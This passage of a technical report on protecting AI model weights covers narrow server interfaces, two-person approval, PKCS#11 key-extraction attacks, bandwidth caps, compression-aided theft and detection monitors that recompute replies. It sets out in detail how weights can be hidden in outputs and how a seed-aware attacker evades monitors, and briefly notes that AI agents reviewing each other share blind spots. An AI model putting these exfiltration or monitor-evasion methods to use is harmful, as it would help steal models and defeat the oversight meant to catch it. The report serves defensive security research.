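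Requests for debugging tools are the hardest to narrow. A debugger can read any value in memory, and the file a program saves when it crashes may contain the weights. Engineers can avoid most of this risk by running the same software elsewhere with random numbers in place of the weights, where they can safely use any tool. This reproduces crashes caused by the software or the size of the model, but not errors that depend on the real values, such as a number that grows too large in one layer. For those, engineers need error codes or a signed diagnostic program.

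### Proxies and emergency access for administrators

Schedulers, storage systems and management tools around the weight server often have wide interfaces that a company can't rewrite. It can put a proxy in front of them. Google describes one called Tool Proxy, which works as follows:

1. An engineer sends a command to the proxy instead of logging in to the server.
2. The proxy records the command and checks whether the engineer may run it.
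3. If the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for a second person to approve it.
4. The proxy runs the command and sends back the result.

The servers accept administrative commands only from the proxy, except in emergencies. This also works for third-party software because the controls are in the proxy.

Tool Proxy is part of Zero Touch Prod, a project that requires every change to Google's running systems to be made by automation, pass a software check or go through an audited emergency route. Google estimates that the project could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated. According to conference slides published by USENIX (2019), engineers set criteria for which outages to count, examined a sample of incident reports and extrapolated to the rest. They found that the savings significantly exceeded the cost of adopting the system.

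The project's promoters produced that estimate by judging after the fact which accidents it would have prevented, and the estimate doesn't cover theft. Still, it suggests that the reliability gains from narrow administrative interfaces can offset part of their cost, which matters to a company that doubts the security benefit.

A proxy restricts access only as much as its policy does. In Google's published example, members of an administrators' group can run a cluster management tool with any parameters once someone approves. If such a tool can start a new program on the machine that holds the weights, so can anyone who gets a request through the proxy. A policy for weight servers should therefore list individual commands and the parameter values each one accepts. The proxy also becomes an attractive target and a single point of failure. Google runs several copies for reliability, and requests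 run under the engineer's identity so that the proxy doesn't need a powerful account of its own.

Administrators sometimes need to act when the normal controls have failed, for example after a faulty update locks everyone out. Companies keep an emergency route for this, called "breakglass" after the covers on fire alarms. Barrett and colleagues recommend limiting it to the team responsible for keeping the service running, monitoring every use and testing it regularly. For the most sensitive network access, they would restrict it to specific rooms with extra physical security. They also suggest that coworkers review each week's uses together. If people keep needing emergency access for the same task, the normal interface probably lacks an operation for it.

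This advice comes from engineers whose first concern is keeping services running. On a weight server, an emergency shell would undo the rest of the design, since an attacker could cause an emergency to use it. A server with no shell, like those in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, is safer. After a failure, operators can erase the weight server and restart it from a signed image, though users lose service in the meantime. The gateway and other machines that cannot reach the weights can keep ordinary emergency access.

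### Two people or two AI agents

Under dual authorisation, the system carries out an operation only after two authorised people approve it. Thiergart and colleagues call for it on operations that involve covered models or the keys that protect them, and would require at least one of the two people to hold the draft's highest clearance. They see it as especially important because private companies cannot vet their staff as thoroughly as a government can.

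A company can enforce the rule with cryptography by splitting a key K between two custodians. It picks a random number A of the same length as K and computes B = K ⊕ A, where ⊕ flips the bits of K wherever A has a 1. Neither share reveals anything about K on its own, but A ⊕ B gives K back. The custodians should enter their shares directly into the protected server, since any computer that combines them will hold the key.

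Approvers can judge a small operation such as "load model 14, version 3" much better than a broad one, because they know what it will do. To approve an hour of shell access, they have to trust the person who wants it. Barrett and colleagues point out that even with a small operation, an engineer may not dare to refuse a manager. They suggest letting approvers refer a doubtful request to a security team afterwards, or having independent staff audit a share of all approvals.

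Approvers also tend to use the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several. The October attack on LiteLLM got past a two-person rule with stolen tokens. For very risky operations, Barrett and colleagues propose that the requester also confirm the request on a hardened phone, so that an attacker has to compromise two different kinds of device.

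As AI agents take over more operational work, companies may be tempted to let one agent approve what another proposes, which Gekker and colleagues argue is weaker than using two people. Dual authorisation works because the reviewers know different things and make largely unrelated mistakes. Agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots, and the same malicious text may fool both.

The size of the effect depends on how closely their mistakes are related. If each reviewer misses a fraction p of malicious requests and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the fraction that gets past both is

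p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of malicious requests. If their mistakes are independent, 1% get past both. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes, a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, about 5% would get past both reviewers. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the finding comes from other kinds of judging and two people who trained in the same team also share blind spots.

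Human reviewers will start approving requests without reading them if agents send hundreds a day. Gekker and colleagues would still rely on people, limits built into hardware or formal proofs instead of a second agent, but would design the system to request human approval less often. A narrow interface makes this easier because nobody has to approve individual queries, and a company that loads a new model every week needs only about 52 approvals a year for loading. An AI reviewer can still be useful as an extra check in addition to the two people.

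### How permitted operations revealed secret keys

HSMs are the closest existing model for a weight server with a narrow interface. Many HSMs, smart cards and security tokens use a standard interface called PKCS#11. Programs refer to each key by a label and ask the device to encrypt, decrypt or sign with it. If the owner marks a key as "sensitive", the device must never reveal it unencrypted. The device may still wrap the key, which means encrypting it under another key, so that the owner can back it up or move it.

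Clulow (2003), in *On the Security of PKCS #11*, showed how a user could combine wrapping and decryption to get a sensitive key T out of the device:

1. Choose a key K that may both wrap keys and decrypt data.
2. Ask the device to wrap T under K. It returns an encrypted copy of T, as the standard allows.
3. Ask the device to decrypt that copy with K, as though it were an ordinary message. It returns T.

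Wrapping and decrypting are each reasonable on their own, and the device carries them out correctly. Forbidding keys that can do both would not fix the problem, because wrapped keys carried no record of their permitted uses. A user could import the same key twice, once for wrapping and once for decrypting. Clulow concluded that a wrapped key must include its permitted uses in a form that nobody can alter.

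Other combinations weakened keys enough for an attacker to guess them. A double-length key for DES, an older encryption method, consists of two 56-bit halves. The device could encrypt each half separately when it wrapped the key. A user could then import the halves as two short keys and search for each on its own, which cut the search from 2¹¹² possibilities to about 2⁵⁷.

Those attacks worked only on keys that the device would wrap. The standard's designers had claimed that other attacks they considered could not compromise a sensitive key. Clulow found a way around this with an operation that combines an existing key with data the user chooses to make a new one. By creating 65,536 related keys, an attacker could find a single-length DES key in about 2³⁹ attempts on average, 65,536 times fewer than a plain search. Clulow also noted that the standard didn't explicitly require dual control,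 so one malicious security officer could reset a user's PIN and use their keys.

In *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens*, Bortolozzo, Focardi and colleagues (2010) tested whether real products had these problems. Their tool, Tookan, works out which operations a device supports and builds a simplified model of them. A model checker then searches the model for a sequence of calls that would reveal a key, and Tookan tries that sequence on the device. Of 17 commercial devices, nine were vulnerable and the other eight had severely restricted functions.

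Secgroup, the research group behind the tool, reports on its website that every device that could wrap sensitive keys was vulnerable. The others avoided attack by leaving that function out. Several devices had a simpler fault and returned a sensitive key to any logged-in user who asked for it. The group found a secure way to configure the standard without adding new cryptography, so wrapping can be safe, but buyers could not assume their device did it safely.

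secgroup's *APDU-level attacks on crypto tokens* describes another mistake. Some devices left it to the driver on the user's computer to enforce limits on how keys could be used. The researchers sent low-level commands straight to the device and bypassed those limits. A weight server should likewise enforce its rules itself, because an attacker who controls the gateway can skip any check that the gateway makes.

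The key-rotation operation in the example specification wraps the weights' key, meaning it encrypts that key under a master key. If callers could supply their own master key, they could decrypt the wrapped key outside the system. The offline signature prevents this, but the operation is still unsafe if the key service will decrypt the wrapped key for anyone who asks. Someone has to examine the two services together, even if different teams run them.

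In the composition attacks described in the SL5 draft, an attacker exploits the same weakness by chaining approved accelerator programs. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether checking whole task lists or merging programs would be practical for training, fine-tuning and interpretability.

The number of call sequences to examine grows quickly with the number of operations in the interface. Five operations can form 125 sequences of three calls, and 20 operations can form 8,000, before counting different inputs. A model checker could search a five-operation design for ways to obtain the decryption key. It would be less useful for protecting the weights, because an attacker can learn them a little at a time. In a simple model of the interface, the operation that returns activations outputs no weights, so a search for calls that output weights would miss this attack.

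### The secure weight module

RAND's 2024 idea of an HSM that holds the weights and runs the model has developed into a more detailed proposal called the secure weight module, with inference as the main or only operation available from outside. Gekker and colleagues describe these parts:

- an accelerator that has only the instructions needed to run transformers, the type of model behind most current language models;
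- a store for the weights that accepts data only once, separate from the memory for queries and answers and connected to it by fixed paths;
- an independent monitor that checks that the chip is carrying out only valid operations;
- an enclosure that detects attempts to open it and erases the secrets inside;
- attestation, so that the company can check the device before sending it the weights.

The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or driver, and no general-purpose instructions. An attacker who found a flaw in its query handling would have no instruction for copying the weights to the output. Gekker and colleagues say that even the best current TEEs depend on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if compromised. They also think a simple single-purpose chip may be easier to verify formally than an ordinary GPU. The company would still have to trust the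 chip's designers and manufacturer.

Nobody has built a module with these advantages. Existing HSMs contain fairly simple cryptographic circuits, but this one would need the equivalent of a full GPU inside its protective casing. The current US standard for such devices was not written with the strongest states in mind, and leading firms estimate that protection against physical attacks by those states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop. Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to be several years from production, and suggest that it should slow large models by less than 10%.

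The interface needs research as well as engineering. Even a perfect module returns answers, and a rival who collects enough of them can train a copy of the model. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning only the most likely tokens, withholding the model's written reasoning, adding noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of queries. They say that decades of research made HSM operations provably safe and that nothing comparable exists for inference. Their claim about HSMs seems optimistic, since devices vulnerable to the PKCS#11 attacks were still on sale years after Clulow published his results.

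Some of the module's restrictions would also make it harder to use. If the store accepts the weights only once, they can't be fine-tuned in place, and a chip built for today's transformers may not run the next type of model. Engineers would need diagnostic reports that reveal nothing about the weights. Someone also has to hold the keys that identify genuine modules, as the chip maker does for current TEEs.

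Gekker and colleagues want operators to be able to fix the module's firmware securely, but anyone who can install new firmware might be able to add an operation that returns the weights. The hardware would have to prevent this whatever the firmware does, and operators could fix a flaw in that part of the hardware only by replacing the device.

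## Limiting how much can leave through the permitted interface

An attacker who controls the inference server can hide pieces of the weights in its answers, even if the interface has no operation for returning weights. They can then ask questions from a customer account and collect the pieces from the replies. Hiding data in innocent-looking messages is called steganography.

The defence relies on the weights being far larger than any one answer. In the example specification, an answer has at most 10,000 tokens. Each token, chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, carries about 17 bits, so a full answer holds at most 170,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, so the thief would need about 47 million full-length answers to copy it.

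### How long a copy takes

Copying a terabyte takes 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, so an intruder could finish overnight. A cap of 1 megabit per second would give a security team 93 days to notice the intruder before the copy finished.

The cap also has to be high enough to let legitimate answers out. A public service that produces a million tokens per second, at about four bytes of text each, needs 32 megabits per second, or about 350 gigabytes a day. This amount is realistic, since Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres. An attacker who could use all of the service's outgoing capacity would have the model in 2.9 days, and the operator could not lower the cap without cutting off customers.

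But the operator can make the legitimate traffic smaller. Sending token numbers instead of text takes 17 bits per token instead of 32, so the operator can roughly halve the cap, and a full copy of the weights then takes 5.4 days to send out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) counts strict upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences, and credits an earlier proposal by Greenblatt with the idea of compressing replies so that the limits can be tighter still.

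A careful attacker would not use the full capacity anyway, because every customer would start receiving nonsense. Brown and colleagues estimate the time for a thief who hides data only in replies to accounts they control:

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

Here M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the bits that can hide data. In the paper's example, the model has 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, the thief runs 200,000 accounts that each receive ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of the bits can hide data. Without compression, the theft would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years.

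### Compression and partial theft

Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed version still has to run quickly. A thief only needs to rebuild a working model later, and can use a lot of computing time to do it. Brown and colleagues designed a compression method for that purpose. It divides the weights into small groups, replaces each group with the closest match from a shared list, and repeats this on the remaining errors. After the theft, the weights are unpacked and the model is briefly retrained to repair the damage from compression.

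They tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model that normally uses 16 bits per weight. At 1.15 bits per weight, its score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The retraining used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. At 0.58 bits, the score was 48.4%, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

Applied to the trillion-weight model, which starts at 8 bits per weight, the same levels of compression would shorten the theft as follows:

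| Outgoing rate | Uncompressed | 1.15 bits per weight | 0.58 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 32 megabits per second (the public service) | 2.9 days | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 13 days | 6.7 days |

Nobody has shown that a leading model would still work well after such heavy compression. A larger model, Qwen2-7B, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, although it had only a twentieth as much retraining. Brown and colleagues say that thieves could achieve 16-fold to 100-fold compression. The upper end relies on a 70-billion-weight model. They measured how closely its compressed weights matched the originals but didn't test how well the compressed model worked. Larger models seemed easier to compress by that measure, though, so an operator setting a cap should assume that a thief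 needs to move much less than the full file.

In the example with 200,000 accounts, compressing the model to a thirty-second of its size cuts the time needed to steal it from 6,000 days to 188. Images are much larger than text, so if each user also receives one image a day, the theft takes 118 days without compression and less than four with it. An operator can avoid this by running the image and speech programs on other machines, so that the server holding the language model sends only text. The operator can then cap how much data that server sends.

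The thief also has to stay hidden the whole time. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues assume that p is 0.1%. At that rate, the chance of success for text alone is 0.2% without compression and 83% with it. If better monitoring raised p to 1%, the chance with compression would drop to 15%. A cap is therefore more useful to a company that is good at detecting intruders.

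These estimates count only complete copies. Brown and colleagues assumed that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, but did not test this. The assumption seems likely to hold for a thief who has half the layers, since each layer needs the output of the one before, but it is less clear for one who has 95% of the weights and enough computing power to train replacements for the rest. Compression is also a kind of partial theft, because the thief leaves most of the bits behind and still gets a usable model.

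One proposed defence is to keep changing the weights so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. Some parts of a model can be changed this way without affecting its output. In an attention layer, two matrices W₁ and W₂ affect the result only through the product W₁ᵀW₂, so the server can change both while keeping the product the same. But a thief can use that product to realign the pieces. Brown and colleagues did this for one layer and recovered useful weights with only tens of training steps, though rebuilding a whole model was much harder. They also trained a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3–10% harder to compress.

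They had more success with a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. The mark takes a tenth of a second to add and survived further training, but they did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it. The mark can help a company trace a leak but doesn't slow the theft.

### Caps in the SL5 draft and at Anthropic

An attacker who controls the inference server can bypass any limit set in its software, so the SL5 draft requires hardware to enforce SC-7(10), its cap on data leaving a Weight Enclave. For example, if the equipment at both ends of a serial cable can run no faster than 115,200 bits per second, sending a terabyte takes more than two years, whatever the software does.

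According to the draft, this control assumes that the protected model is substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If it isn't, the company needs other controls. The assumption holds easily for a research staff. A cap of 1 megabit per second lets through about 31,000 tokens of text per second, or 2.7 million a day for each of 1,000 researchers, far more than anyone could read.

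Automated research may be harder to fit under an output cap. If 10,000 copies of a model each write 100 tokens per second, they produce as much text as the public service in the earlier example. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping most of this text inside the enclave, which can remove the model's written reasoning before sending an answer, combine many results into one, or send out only a high-level plan for less capable models to carry out. If reasoning made up nine tenths of the text, removing it would allow a cap ten times lower, and copying out the full weights would take 29 days instead of 2.9. The draft leaves the limits open because they depend on the size of the model and on how long a theft the company is prepared to rule out.

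Anthropic already limits outbound bandwidth on a public service. It introduced the limits in May 2025 as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits preliminary and more experimental than the other measures. The company expected them to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they weren't yet that low. It said that setting the limits had already forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which had improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It also saw the limits as preparation for a possible later move to air-gapped networks.

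In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic listed bandwidth limits first among ten notable controls on its weights. It said they made large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable", a more modest claim than its 2025 goal. Neither document gives the rate, so outsiders can't repeat the arithmetic for Anthropic's models. The limits were still on the list in the next report, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had removed caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version without saying which, so the bandwidth limits may have known weaknesses.

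### Checking replies by recomputing them

A cap applies equally to all outgoing bits. Rinberg and colleagues try to reduce the share of those bits that can carry hidden data by checking whether the model would have produced each reply.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server then uses random numbers to choose one. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt, settings and seed should be able to repeat the calculation and get the same tokens. An attacker who changes a token to hide data creates a mismatch. The check works as follows:

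1. The gateway records each prompt and reply, along with the seed and the version of the model.
2. An isolated verification server chooses some of these records at random, without letting the inference server know which.
3. It runs the model over the prompt and reply together and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
4. The security team investigates large differences. Alternatively, the system can hold back a reply until it passes.

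Checking a reply takes less hardware time than writing it because the model can process every position at once. Writing must proceed one token at a time, which typically uses the hardware three to five times less efficiently.

Even an honest server can produce different outputs from the same input. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and the order depends on how many other requests the accelerator is handling. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. The verifier therefore has to accept more than one token at some positions, and an attacker can hide data in the choice between them.

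The verifier still limits how much a reply can hide. If it would accept any of k tokens at some position, the choice conveys at most log₂ k bits, so two acceptable tokens give at most one bit and a single acceptable token gives none. Rinberg and colleagues found that only about 2% of positions had more than one acceptable token. If each of those had two, a reply could hide an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with 17 if the attacker could choose any token.

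That figure is a simplification, so they also measured the limit on replies to 500 real user prompts, using four open models. For the largest, with 30 billion weights, the check reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. On the public service described earlier, a theft that would take 2.9 days without the check would take about 19 months with it. If the thief also compressed the weights to 1.15 bits each, the theft would take just under three months.

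The main practical difficulty is false alarms. The paper reports a false-alarm rate below 1% in its abstract but 0.01% in its list of results. The method judges individual tokens, so at a million tokens per second, the first rate would mean up to 10,000 false alarms a second and the second would mean 100. A security team couldn't investigate each one at either rate, and Rinberg and colleagues left operators to decide how to combine the evidence.

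In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) first tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method classed as dangerous. Across 250 replies, the rule raised an alarm on at least 98% of honest streams. It also missed every stream from an attacker who didn't know the seed, because that attacker used only likely tokens.

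Their alternative combines weak evidence from many replies. The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1, and checks whether each reply contains a mismatch too large for rounding to explain easily. Suppose 10% of honest replies do. The monitor might then multiply the score by 5.5 after each such reply and by 0.5 after any other. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches the alarm threshold of 200 is at most one in 200, however long the monitor runs. An attacker who causes more of these mismatches pushes the score up. After allowing for errors in measuring the honest rate, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

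The new monitor never raised a false alarm in the tests. It caught every stream from the attacker without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. An attacker who knows the seed can evade it better by changing tokens only where there is nearly a tie. On one model, the monitor caught such an attacker every time at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 replies. On another, whose honest replies varied more, it missed every attack at 0.030 bits per token. It is safer to plan for an attacker who knows the seed, since someone who controls the whole inference server would probably have it.

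At 0.030 bits per token and a million output tokens per second, stealing the trillion-weight model would take about eight years, or a little over one year if the weights were compressed to 1.15 bits each. These estimates assume that every reply carries stolen data and that the monitor misses it throughout, but the tests covered only 250 replies. A 256-bit decryption key would still fit in about 8,400 tokens, less than one full-length answer, so the server should erase the key after loading the model.

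Verification also adds to the trusted computing base. The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, and attackers must not be able to reach the server or the logs. The server can be slow and almost completely isolated, because it only has to report which replies failed. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it on separate hardware and software, possibly in a TEE. The guarantee doesn't cover side channels, and attackers may be able to find prompts that produce an unusual number of near-ties. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that their monitor may need recalibrating if the mix of prompts changes.

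### What honest answers reveal

All of these measures check for replies that the model would not have given. A rival can also learn from genuine replies, without breaking into anything.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the public interface. A model's last step multiplies a list of internal values h by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

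z = Wh

The list h might have 1,000 entries and the list of scores 50,000, so the scores can vary in only 1,000 independent ways. Someone who collects slightly more than 1,000 complete lists of scores can count those ways to find the length of h, then calculate W up to an unknown change of coordinates. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities only for the few most likely tokens, but it also let callers raise the score of any token, so they could move each token into that group in turn and read its probability.

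Recovering the layer cost less than $20 for each of the two models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues also found the length of h for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, chiefly to stop callers from combining adjusted scores with the returned probabilities. The attack is now mainly of historical interest. It never recovered the deeper layers, and in a trillion-weight model with 10,000 internal values and a vocabulary of 100,000, the last layer would contain only 0.1% of the weights.

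Distillation, or training another model on a strong model's answers, gives a rival much more. The new model has different weights but acquires some of the same abilities. Brown and colleagues say that such copies typically perform significantly worse than the original, but a weaker copy is good enough for some purposes.

Governments are now in dispute over distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes a US official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but also people familiar with the Chinese developers who call it one of several reasons. Distillation is common and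 legal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

A smaller trusted base would not have prevented either kind of copying, because a server with a verified kernel and no flaws would have given the same answers. Bandwidth caps don't help either, because distillation needs so little data. According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and they measurably improve another model at coding, cyber-offence or biology. If each transcript had 10,000 tokens, the whole collection would be about 400 megabytes, which could be sent in less than an hour under a cap of 1 megabit per second.

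Anthropic tries to make each answer less useful as training material. It shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. On Claude Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases much of the text the main model writes between tool calls. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and cyber-offence, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people deliberately trying to get around them.

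Other proposals limit what each query can reveal. Rinberg and colleagues can already calculate such a limit for hidden data by summing log₂ k over the positions in a reply. They suggest lowering the limit by having the server break near-ties with a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, which would leave an attacker fewer choices. An operator could also slow down any account or accelerator that produces too many suspicious tokens.

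An interface that limits outgoing bits should also withhold probabilities. A full list of probabilities for 100,000 tokens, at four bytes each, takes 3.2 million bits for every token of the answer, while the chosen token alone takes 17. Returning only the chosen token makes attacks like the one on ada far more expensive.

The number of bits sent out is a poor measure of distillation risk, because a short, well-chosen explanation may improve another model more than a long conversation. A useful limit would have to be based on how much a rival's model improves per query, which depends on the questions, the rival's existing model and its training method. Operators can test particular cases, as Anthropic did, but those tests don't establish a maximum for a rival with a better method. Making distillation harder could also increase the risk of theft. The blogger's summary reports that Anthropic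 expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes the easier ways of copying a model.

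## What companies have deployed and what audits and intrusions have shown

AI companies publish little about how they isolate their weights. The most detailed public accounts of model servers with restricted access come from Apple, Google and Meta, which built those servers to keep users' messages private. Stealing weights requires breaking into the same kind of machine as stealing messages, so the designs and their audits are useful evidence here.

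### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, a service for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers use Apple's own chips and a reduced operating system, built from parts of iOS and macOS that Apple hardened and adapted to run language models.

Apple left out the tools that data-centre staff usually depend on, including remote shells, interactive debuggers and general-purpose logging. Staff receive only logs and measurements that Apple has specified and audited in advance. They cannot load extra software onto a running server, even during an outage.

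The service handles a request as follows:

1. The user's device receives a list of available servers and checks that each one is running software listed in a public log.
2. The device encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. The load balancers that pass it along cannot.
3. On the server, the code that first processes the request has its own separate memory, which limits what a flaw in that code can expose.
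4. The model computes an answer, and the server then deletes the request.

The server also encrypts its data storage with random keys that change at every restart. It never saves the old keys, so anything a program left on the disk by mistake becomes unreadable.

A server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine, and unlike a vLLM server, it can't generate new code while running.

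Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version of Private Cloud Compute, including the operating system and boot firmware, within 90 days of entering it in the log. It also offers tools for running a nearly identical copy on a Mac. According to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*, researchers can earn up to $1 million for showing they can run any code with any privileges. Apple publishes only part of the source code, so researchers mostly work from compiled programs. A new version can also be in use for weeks before they see it.

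Users still have to trust Apple's chips and trust Apple not to sign malicious software, but a malicious version would have to appear in the public log, where someone could find it. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) adds that Apple can keep its promise to retain no user data only if the servers run models and don't train them. If they also trained models on the data, some of it would probably remain.

### Which of Apple's features would protect weights

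All of Apple's main promises concern users' data. Apple does protect its model files with the same mechanism that protects its system software, but that mechanism stops people from altering files, not from copying them. Some of the other features would help to keep weights secret:

| Feature | Purpose in Apple's service | Use for weights |
|---|---|---|
| No remote shell or debugger | Staff cannot look at requests | Staff and intruders cannot use these tools to copy weights |
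| Only pre-specified logs | Requests do not end up in log files | Closes one way of getting weights out |
| Only signed code, with none added later | Nobody can add a program that saves requests | Nobody can add a program that copies weights |
| Devices check a server's software first | Requests go only to known software | A key service can do the same before it releases the weights' key |
| Published software images | Outsiders can check Apple's promises | Outsiders may find flaws, but so may thieves |
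| Deleting data after each request | A later break-in exposes no old requests | None, because the weights must stay in memory |
| Spreading requests over many servers | One compromised server exposes few requests | None, because any group of servers running the model holds all of it |

The last row matters most. Apple accepts that a highly skilled attacker with physical access might defeat the protection on one server. It limits the damage by giving each server only a small share of the requests and by hiding from the load balancer who sent them. Someone protecting weights can't limit the damage this way, so the protection has to work on every machine.

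Apple has since begun to run some requests in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an unusually cautious design in which Apple treats every component as part of the trusted computing base, from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application, even though confidential computing is supposed to exclude the host. This is realistic, because researchers have defeated memory encryption cheaply.

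For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation must also rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a thief with a stolen Intel attestation key would still have to defeat the second vendor's hardware. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the service, and it holds the servers' attested keys in a separate virtual machine that accepts no outside input. All of these measures would also work for protecting model weights. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so its announcement partly described protections it had committed to but not yet deployed.

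### Google's Private AI Compute

Private AI Compute, Google's counterpart to Apple's service, handles requests from devices such as Pixel phones. The main public evidence about it comes from a review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) describes how a request passes through several TEEs on ordinary processors before it reaches the TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which run the model.

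Three parts of Google's infrastructure remain trusted:

- Borg Prime, the program that schedules all tasks on Google's network, also checks attestations and issues the tokens that let servers recognise each other.
- Keystore holds the private key that decrypts users' requests.
- The TPUs process the requests unencrypted.

Google has procedures to stop any single employee from compromising one of these parts. NCC Group concluded that user data could get out only if Google as a whole decided to release it. In its view, no practical design could take that power away from the company that builds the chips. This matters to users but much less to a company protecting its own weights, which only has to guard against intruders and individual employees. Borg Prime, a shared scheduler that decides which software the other servers trust, is more of a concern because an attacker who controlled it could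 have a malicious server accepted as genuine.

NCC Group reported 11 findings, none of high severity. Two of the three medium-severity findings would let an attacker exhaust a program's memory, and the third could let an attacker link a request to a user through its timing. Google said it was fixing the first two and argued that the number of people using the service makes the timing attack hard to carry out. The final report, from November 2025, lists all 11 findings as "Reported", which means NCC Group had not confirmed any fixes.

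Two minor observations in the review would matter more if the system protected model weights. Its three main programs are allowed to contact more than 370 internal services, and NCC Group could give each service only a light check. Google had already cut the list to the services it considered necessary. Google's team also acknowledged that a malicious program could ignore the list. For a program with access to weights, 370 permitted destinations would be far too many to examine as carefully as the five operations in the earlier example interface.

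The other observation was that Google had turned off the usual feature that saves a program's memory when it crashes, but two settings in the program that serves the model left a remote version on. Google said that this version collected only metadata. If it saved memory contents, the file could include the weights. Anderson and colleagues had no direct access to the systems and watched a demonstration over a shared screen.

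Google publishes hashes of the programs it runs, but at the time of the review outsiders needed Google's permission to inspect the system. Google said it planned to open up more of the code and to let experts check the attestations.

### Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features, such as summaries of unread chats, on WhatsApp messages. It uses virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, with NVIDIA H100 GPUs in confidential mode. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026) describes restrictions much like Apple's. Meta removed remote login, console access and ordinary network interfaces from the virtual machines. A log entry can leave only if it matches an approved pattern, and the patterns are part of the attested software.

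Meta used more standard software than Apple did. Each protected machine runs a Linux kernel, GPU drivers and vLLM, and a flaw in any of them could expose messages or weights. The application runs in a container, which adds only a weak barrier. Users also have to trust AMD, NVIDIA and Meta's build process. Fastly hides users' IP addresses from Meta, and Cloudflare keeps the log of approved software, so users have to trust that neither company colludes with Meta.

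According to Meta's *WhatsApp Private Processing* page for bug hunters, outside researchers can request an attestation from the service and compare the software's hash with the published one.

Meta hired Trail of Bits and NCC Group to review the system in 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports Trail of Bits' results, and *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports NCC Group's. The table compares both reviews with the review of Google's system.

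| Review | Person-days | High | Medium | Low | Informational | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, by Trail of Bits | 60 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 16 fixed, 4 partly fixed, 8 not fixed |
| Meta, by NCC Group | 115 | 0 | 3 | 14 | 4 | 16 fixed, 4 accepted as risks, 1 not fixed |
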